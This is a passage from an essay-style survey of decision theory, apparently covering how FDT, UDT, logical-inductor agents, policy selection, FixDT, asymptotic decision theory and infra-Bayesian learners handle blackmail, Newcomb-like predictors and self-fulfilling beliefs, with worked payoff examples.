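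Refusing to pay in XOR blackmail isn't open to this objection, because paying the letter-writer doesn't remove any termites. In Schwarz's case, paying $1 would prevent the ruin. His position is therefore stronger than the evidentialist's argument for paying the letter-writer, because he compares two things the same person could do, while the evidentialist compares people whose houses have termites with people whose houses don't.

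Schwarz also proposes making an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants. A proud person who would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than give in will refuse without going against his own preferences. In the small game, an agent that valued defying "B" at more than 1 would do A after either announcement, and could still follow CDT. One of his readers objects that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. Changing the agent's desires is also less flexible, because an agent that enjoys defiance will defy a mistaken announcement even when no policy it would have chosen requires it to.

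### How often does the policy backfire?

Another reader objected that Schwarz's examples are impossible if the predictor is perfect. A perfect blackmailer would never approach someone who was going to refuse, so nobody would ever have to follow the part of the policy that harms them. Schwarz answered that he meant the blackmailer to be fallible. People would then sometimes have to follow that part, and it matters how often.

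In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret and cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her $1,000 within a day. She wants to start it only if the agent will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. If her error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. In general, the agent refuses only if her error rate is below the payment she demands divided by the damage the agent would suffer.

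In the $1 case, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses only if the blackmailer is wrong less than once in a million times. Suppose she is wrong once in two million times and has ten million potential targets. If they would all pay, they lose $10 million in total, whereas if they would all refuse, she mistakenly blackmails five of them, and their ruin is equivalent to losing $5 million. A policy of refusing therefore halves the total loss, but each of the five could have avoided ruin by paying $1.

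A reader pointed out in 2022 that an FDT agent would often pay such a small demand, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. Schwarz agreed, but replied that the agent would still refuse if the blackmailer were reliable enough. Both are right. A smaller demand makes the required sacrifice look more absurd, but it also means that fewer people have to make it.

Some defenders of FDT say that a person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that refusing makes this more likely. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The arithmetic doesn't depend on this dispute. The five people in the example are real, and the case for refusing is based on the other people the policy protects, or on what each of the five would have chosen before knowing they would be unlucky.

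Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to judge a decision theory by its results in many different situations, regardless of how the agent got into them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is right, and that neither side can refute the other from neutral premises. The population average matters more for the narrower question of who controls whom, because a predictor considers how people would respond when deciding whom to approach.

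An agent that honours predictions also has to beware of people who only claim to have made one. Schwarz and a reader described such a case in the comments. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog and later asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid the full $20 only because she had predicted that FDT would tell him to return the $9, and that otherwise she would have paid him $10. An FDT agent in Fred's position returns the money, because keeping $11 is better than getting $10.

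A policy of returning the money gains Fred $1 if Alice's story is true and loses him $9 if it is false. So he should adopt it only if at least nine out of ten such stories are true, and that proportion will probably fall once people learn that he pays.

### Messages the agent didn't foresee

Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A Bayesian agent can do this in theory, because its prior already includes all the possibilities. An agent smaller than its world has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

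With two actions, the number of policies also doubles with each additional message. Twenty possible messages give 2²⁰ policies, or more than a million, and a predictor that can speak in sentences has far more than 20 messages. A simple rule covers more messages but leaves some cases unclear. Suppose Dan, who used to order whatever his sister Ruth predicted, resolves to have the lamb whichever dish she names. She then tells him, "Either the lamb is off or you'll have the fish." His rule doesn't settle whether this counts as a forecast. If he ignores everything she says, he may not learn that the kitchen has run out of lamb.

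An agent that receives an unforeseen message could ask what it would have decided if it had thought of the message earlier. To do this, it has to imagine an earlier self that understands the message but hasn't received it, and decide what else that self knows. The imagined self may choose a foolish policy if it knows too little about predictors, but if it knows too much, it may already have the information the agent was trying to set aside.

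### Who commits first?

Fixing on A works in the small game because the predictor would rather announce "A" than be wrong. If the predictor instead commits in advance to announcing "B" every time, true or not, an agent that takes her rule as given earns 0 for doing A and 1 for doing B. It therefore does B, which is what she wanted and makes her announcement true. She benefits from the commitment because the agent is willing to adapt its policy to her rule. Had she known that the agent would do A regardless, she would have gained nothing by committing, and her announcement would have been false.

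The blackmailer with the program could exploit the same flexibility. An FDT agent pays her if she is wrong about more than 0.1% of the people who would refuse, so she could make some of these mistakes on purpose. If she commits to starting the program against 0.2% of the people she expects to refuse, refusing costs $2,000 on average and paying costs $1,000. An agent that takes her rule as given will pay, and she never suffers the damage herself. Against someone who would refuse whatever her rule was, the rule would lose her $2,000 on average, so she would have no reason to adopt it.

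The agent can respond by choosing its policy earlier, based on the rules that predictors might adopt. But a predictor can also reason about that choice. Each side does better if the other has to adapt to it, and the instruction to pick the best policy doesn't determine which side should adapt.

A predictor may also have studied the agent before the agent could commit. Soares and Fallenstein call one such case "retro blackmail". It is the same as their computer virus story, except that the researcher has a copy of the stock-trading agent's original program, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

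A CDT agent assumes that its present choice can't affect what the researcher infers from the old copy. If the researcher already expects payment, the virus will be released even if the agent rewrites itself, and paying will then be cheaper than refusing, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself to refuse. It might spend $49 million to stop someone else from making the change, since paying would save it $50 million once the virus was out. Choosing a policy instead of an action doesn't solve this if the agent still evaluates the policy by its causal effects.

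UDT avoids the trap because the agent chooses a policy and also recognises that the program the researcher is studying will reason as it does. If the agent decides to rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher can predict this from the original program and won't release the virus. So the agent doesn't have to commit before the researcher obtains the program, as long as the original program would lead it to commit later.

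### When the unknown is a computation

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a problem with returning to an earlier state of knowledge. An agent knows the value of a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know the bit and considers both values equally likely. The agent takes 5 or 10, and its utility is

(A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000,

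where A is the number it takes and Q is the predictor's probability. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward for being an agent that would have taken 5 if the bit had been 0. With a predictor who foresees its policy correctly, the four possible policies earn the following:

| If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Utility when 0 | Utility when 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 | Take 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
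| Take 5 | Take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
| Take 10 | Take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| Take 10 | Take 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that uses a logical inductor and explores eventually takes 10 almost every time. When the bit is 0, the agent gains nothing from the prediction, so it prefers 10 to 5. When the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it again prefers 10. In Garrabrant's earlier game, the agent went wrong because the predictor couldn't foresee its exploration. Here the agent misses the large reward even though the predictor can.

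Garrabrant argues that such problems are common. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that the same refusal gives nothing away when they do have one. Poker players do something similar when they play weak and strong hands the same way. An agent that hadn't yet learned the bit would want to commit to taking 5 if the bit turned out to be 0, so it would prefer to stop using its own decision theory.

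UDT solves the problem for a Bayesian agent, which starts with a fixed list of possibilities and a probability for each, and rules some out as it learns. The agent can return to its original probabilities, treat the bit as unknown, and choose the policy in the first row.

A logical inductor has no such list to return to. Its market prices change as proofs arrive and traders gain or lose money. Prices from an earlier day aren't a simple substitute because, although they may not reflect the bit, they may also reflect too little mathematics to predict what each policy would lead to. Garrabrant mentions universal inductors, an attempt to give inductors something like a prior, but says they don't work for this purpose.

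An ordinary prior doesn't help when the unknown fact is mathematical, such as a distant digit of pi. Such a prior assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, so the agent has no earlier state in which it was unsure of the digit.

If the agent is a computer program, its response to each message is also a mathematical fact. To compare policies, it must work out what a predictor would say if the program gave outputs that it doesn't give. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good account of such impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply that box B is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. The same feature of logic produces the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem.

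Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which involves no contradiction because such agents could exist. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, so Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical. But they have no general method for working out what else would change if the program's output were different. In the small game, we can read the best policy off a table because someone has already worked out what the predictor would announce in each case, but an agent inside the game has to work this out for itself.

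## Can an agent learn such responses from experience?

An agent that can't calculate the results of each response policy could try some policies and see what happens. Ordinary random exploration doesn't test policies in this way. For example, the security guard that steals at random never learns what happens to a guard that everyone expects to steal.

### Experimenting in the open

Demski's forum post *Predictable Exploration* considers the most direct remedy, experimenting in a way that others can foresee. If the interviewer knew that the guard was going to steal on a given night, she wouldn't hire it that night, and the guard would learn that it earns nothing when she expects it to steal. An agent that predictably experimented with taking only box B in Newcomb's problem would find the box full.

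Demski sees two difficulties with this. If the agent can predict its own experiment, it already knows which action it will take, so its estimates for the other actions may be undefined or badly wrong, as in the five-and-ten problem. Opponents can also exploit an action they predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that openly experiments with cooperating will probably find that its opponent defects, and will learn to defect too.

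Demski suggests that an agent facing opponents experiment with policies instead of single actions. His example is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If NicerBot adds five percentage points, an opponent who knows this does best by cooperating 95% of the time. NicerBot then always cooperates and gets 1.9 on average, while the opponent gets 2.05. An agent that openly tried this policy would learn that it gets almost twice as much this way as from mutual defection.

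The extra five points matter when two NicerBots meet. If each only matched the other's probability of cooperating, any shared probability would be self-fulfilling, including zero. Because each tries to cooperate slightly more often than the other, the only stable result is that both always cooperate.

### An opponent who teaches

Demski expects LIEDT and LICDT agents to defect against NicerBot. A very sophisticated opponent might defect too, because she can look beyond the current round. She could punish NicerBot and cooperate only when the agent tries something more generous, such as adding 40 percentage points.

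| Agent's policy | Opponent's response | Agent gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add 5 points | Always defects | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Add 40 points | Cooperates 60% of the time | 1.20 | 2.40 |

An agent that learned from these experiments would adopt the generous policy. The opponent chooses the agent's policy by choosing which of the agent's experiments succeed, just as Ruth chose her brother's dinner by choosing which forecast to make.

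This opponent is trying to get the agent to stop being NicerBot, and she can do that because the agent is still learning which policy to use. A reader objected that nobody can really exploit NicerBot, since it won't cooperate with a defector, but that is true only of an agent that will always be NicerBot. Such an agent loses only 0.05 a round to a defector.

### Choosing a policy before thinking for long

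Demski addresses the other difficulty, the agent's foreknowledge of its own experiments, by splitting the decision into two stages. The agent first uses an early stage of its logical inductor to choose a policy, occasionally picking one as an experiment. It then runs the inductor for longer and applies the policy, which specifies how to act on the later, better-informed beliefs. The early stage can learn from the experiments because it can't predict them, but anyone who has thought for longer can still predict them.

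This approximates UDT, with the early stage serving as the earlier self that picks the policy. Demski tries it on a series of standard cases in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017).

In XOR blackmail, the agent learns to refuse to pay. It chooses its policy before it knows whether a letter will come, so it judges the policy by all the rounds, while LICDT counts only those with letters. In the repeated version, where a disaster costs 2 and the researcher asks for 1, refusing loses an average of 0.02 per round and paying loses 1.01.

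The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what she predicted. If the agent uses that knowledge, it takes both boxes, and she expects it to. But she has enough computing power to simulate the early stage, so a policy chosen there can influence her prediction. The agent therefore learns to take one box. If she fills box B whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent learns to take only box B just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

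The agent still fails Troll Bridge. Demski expects the early stage to eventually find the proof that crossing leads to an explosion, however slowly its thinking time grows. The agent then stops crossing except as an experiment.

### How early is early enough?

The method depends on choosing the policy at the right moment. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is a distant digit of pi that takes 10,000 steps to calculate. An inductor that has run for 1,000 steps can't yet predict the digit, so it can correctly rate paying as the better policy. After 100,000 steps it can predict the digit, and if the agent has lost, it counts only the cost of paying. Choosing after 100 steps would also work for digits that are easier to calculate, but the inductor may not have learned enough by then to identify a good policy.

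A slower-growing early stage handles more problems but takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski calls this a real trade-off and offers no principled way to settle it. One reader suggested adding stages, each of which decides how the next will decide. Another replied that extra stages would better protect the agent from information it shouldn't use, but would also give more power to its earliest and silliest beliefs. That reader thinks the problem has no general solution, because the agent would already have to know which information to set aside.

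Sometimes even choosing at the earliest stage is too late. In another of Demski's cases, someone builds an agent but switches it on only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It would choose to plant them if it didn't yet know whether it existed. But if its starting information includes facts about itself, it can infer that it exists even at its earliest stage, and so it sees no reason to plant anything.

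### Picking one's own self-fulfilling belief

Ruth chose which self-fulfilling forecast Dan heard. Demski's post *FixDT* describes an agent that makes this kind of choice for itself. The name, which Garrabrant suggested, stands for "fixed-point decision theory".

The agent starts with a function that takes any set of probabilities it might adopt and returns the probabilities that would then be correct. It must choose a fixed point of this function, so that adopting its beliefs doesn't make them false. If there are several fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility. In the small game where A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, the agent could believe that it will do A or that it will do B, and either belief would come true. It therefore believes that it will do A.

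A predictor who speaks first can remove this choice. If the agent trusts her and she announces "B", it can no longer consistently believe that it will do A. To prevent this, the agent would have to decide how to respond before hearing her, as UDT does. Demski lists combining FixDT with updateless reasoning as future work.

The agent also has to learn which beliefs are self-fulfilling, and it can observe only events, not their probabilities. Suppose a robot's motor runs with whatever probability the robot assigns to its running. The robot gives equal weight to this true hypothesis and to a false one, that the motor runs with half that probability. If the robot assigns probability p, the two hypotheses predict 0.75p on average, which equals p only when p is zero. The robot therefore has to believe that the motor will never run, and the motor never runs. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the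 false one loses no credibility.

Demski thinks an agent can probably learn some fixed points but not others. In the bank-run example, events reward beliefs that move away from the fixed point at 60% and towards those at 10% and 90%. An agent can learn these attractive fixed points, but they may be the ones it least wants to reach.

His example is a news network that reports only accurate forecasts of bank runs and, when several would be accurate, picks the one that leads to the fewest runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The executives then tell them to report 10% fewer runs than they expect. But viewers can notice this and add the 10% back.

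One commenter doesn't mind restricting the agent to attractive fixed points. The commenter describes an agent that controls one of two devices but doesn't know which. The other device behaves like a fair coin. If the device the agent controls exaggerates its beliefs, so that a belief of 60% makes something happen 79% of the time, the agent can learn which device it controls. If the device instead pulls every belief towards 50%, the only fixed point is 50%, so the agent has nothing to choose.

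Another commenter argued that exploration could find the repulsive points too. Demski replied that exploration can never confirm a fixed point the agent doesn't already believe in, because trying it would mean adopting a belief it expects to be false. The commenter answered that the agent could learn from nearby points. If its beliefs push outward on every side of some region, there must be a fixed point inside, and the agent can try it, correct its beliefs and try again. They didn't settle the matter. The commenter's method wouldn't help the robot with the motor, because the robot's beliefs push towards zero from everywhere, so there is no such region.

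### Trusting the most promising model

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is meant to work without exploration. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models of its situation. Each model predicts a result for any strategy plugged into it. The agent first removes any model whose prediction for the agent itself doesn't match the result the agent expects in reality. It then picks the remaining model whose best strategy has the highest predicted result, and follows that strategy. If the result is worse than predicted, the model is less likely to pass the test next time.

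This agent takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor because, under the correct model, an agent that always takes one box finds it full. The write-up's author is 90% confident that the agent also wins in XOR blackmail, but says it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

The agent's optimism is safe only with a finite list of models. Suppose one model predicts that a button will give one electric shock and then a reward on every later press, another predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on without end. After each shock, some model still predicts that the next press will bring the first reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

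The original paper on ADT claimed that, in suitable problems, the agent would do at least as well as any strategy on its list. The write-up gives a counterexample in which an opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 if their moves match. Either move would earn 1 if the agent always made it, so the agent rates them equally, mixes them evenly, and matches the opponent only half the time.

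A follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, proves a more limited guarantee under extra conditions. It adds a test that compares the result of plugging an action into a model with the result of plugging in the agent and conditioning on that action. These results can differ for an agent holding a blackmail letter, because paying is evidence that there is no disaster but doesn't prevent one. The proof therefore doesn't clearly extend to predictors that choose what the agent sees.

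### Holding hypotheses to their promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer describe an agent that learns by holding auctions. Each of its hypotheses recommends an action and promises a reward. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which lets the agent keep testing those that promise more than it currently expects.

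This solves the problem of the rich trader who kept an agent from taking the $10 bill by betting that it was worthless. A hypothesis can recommend the $10, promise what it is worth, and outbid every hypothesis that recommends the $5 without overstating its value. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen instead had traders predict the result of whichever action they were given, but could check their predictions only for the action the agent took. He thought spurious counterfactuals would probably still arise.

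Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that yields at least a certain reward every time the agent takes it, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. With a perfect predictor, taking only box B always yields 10, so the agent learns to take one box.

The theory allows the agent's choices to affect which decisions it faces later. But the agent tries only to do well in the current decision, and it learns only from decisions it has faced. Once a letter from the perfect blackmailer has arrived, a hypothesis that recommends paying can predict the smaller loss and always be right. The agent therefore learns to pay, as LICDT does.

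The theory would help the agent if it instead chose between the two policies at the start of each round, before any letter could arrive. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent does at least as well, on average, as any option whose payoff is random from its point of view. Refusing letters loses an average of 0.02 a round, so in the long run the agent would lose no more than that per round.

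Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which many other learners can't. But they can also come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee by itself. In the game above, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so these outcomes include the savvy opponent's preferred result, which gives the agent 1.20 and her 2.40. The theory therefore doesn't rule out an opponent teaching the agent to be generous.

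### Planning for the worst prediction

Aryal and colleagues based their agent on infra-Bayesian learning, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to set out in 2020. The agent plans for the worst case wherever its hypotheses give no probabilities. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to perfect predictors. The agent treats the prediction as unknown and looks for the policy that does best under the worst possible prediction. If the agent then does something the prediction ruled out, it has reached a contradiction, to which it assigns zero loss. A false prediction therefore can't hurt the agent if the agent gets a chance to contradict it.

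In XOR blackmail, each policy's worst-case average loss is the same as it was before any letter arrived, so refusing is better. If a learning agent has this model among its hypotheses and comes close to the best result the model allows, it must learn to refuse. Unlike the guarantee for the auction-based agent, this one holds even though the agent acts after reading the letter.

A rival hypothesis, that paying prevents termites, would fit everything the agent saw. But it leaves open how often letters will arrive and whether a house that gets no letter has termites. It guarantees the agent nothing better in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to act on it.

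The method fails in the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent never sees the million, so it can never prove her wrong. In the worst case, the agent's response to a full box makes no difference, and it may learn either response.

The post identifies a condition, called pseudocausality, that rules out such problems. A problem fails the condition if a bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. When the condition holds, the best policy under the agent's model is also best for the real problem, in the limit where a very patient agent faces the problem many times.

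Occasional mistakes by the predictor are enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose she fills box B by mistake in 1% of the rounds where she expects the agent to take both boxes. Each mistake lets the agent leave the $1,000 and contradict her prediction. The chance of 500 such rounds without a mistake is less than 1%, so she can't keep expecting the agent to take both without being contradicted. Over enough rounds, the best policy is to leave the $1,000. Such mistakes didn't help the p-chicken agent, because it compared only how much each action earned after it had seen a full box.

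These results describe what a successful learner would do, but the programs that implement them are still simple. The 2026 program by Aryal and colleagues handles only single-step decisions, so it can't yet learn how to respond to a series of letters. Another obstacle is that nobody knows how to make the self-predicting agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explore reliably.

Aryal and colleagues also measured how much planning for the worst can lower an agent's total. They gave their agent two options, and the better one sometimes carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds had this trap but an ordinary Bayesian agent believed only 1% did, the Bayesian agent typically fell about 610 short of the best possible total, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds had the trap and the Bayesian agent knew this, it typically fell 0.4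 short, compared with about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

In another test, one option paid off with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the other between 40% and 80%. The agent didn't know how these probabilities were set in each round. It always took the second option, and would have done so no matter how often the first had paid more, because someone might be making the first look attractive to lure it. A predictor can't mislead this agent by arranging what it sees, but if the first option really is better, the agent won't learn that from experience.
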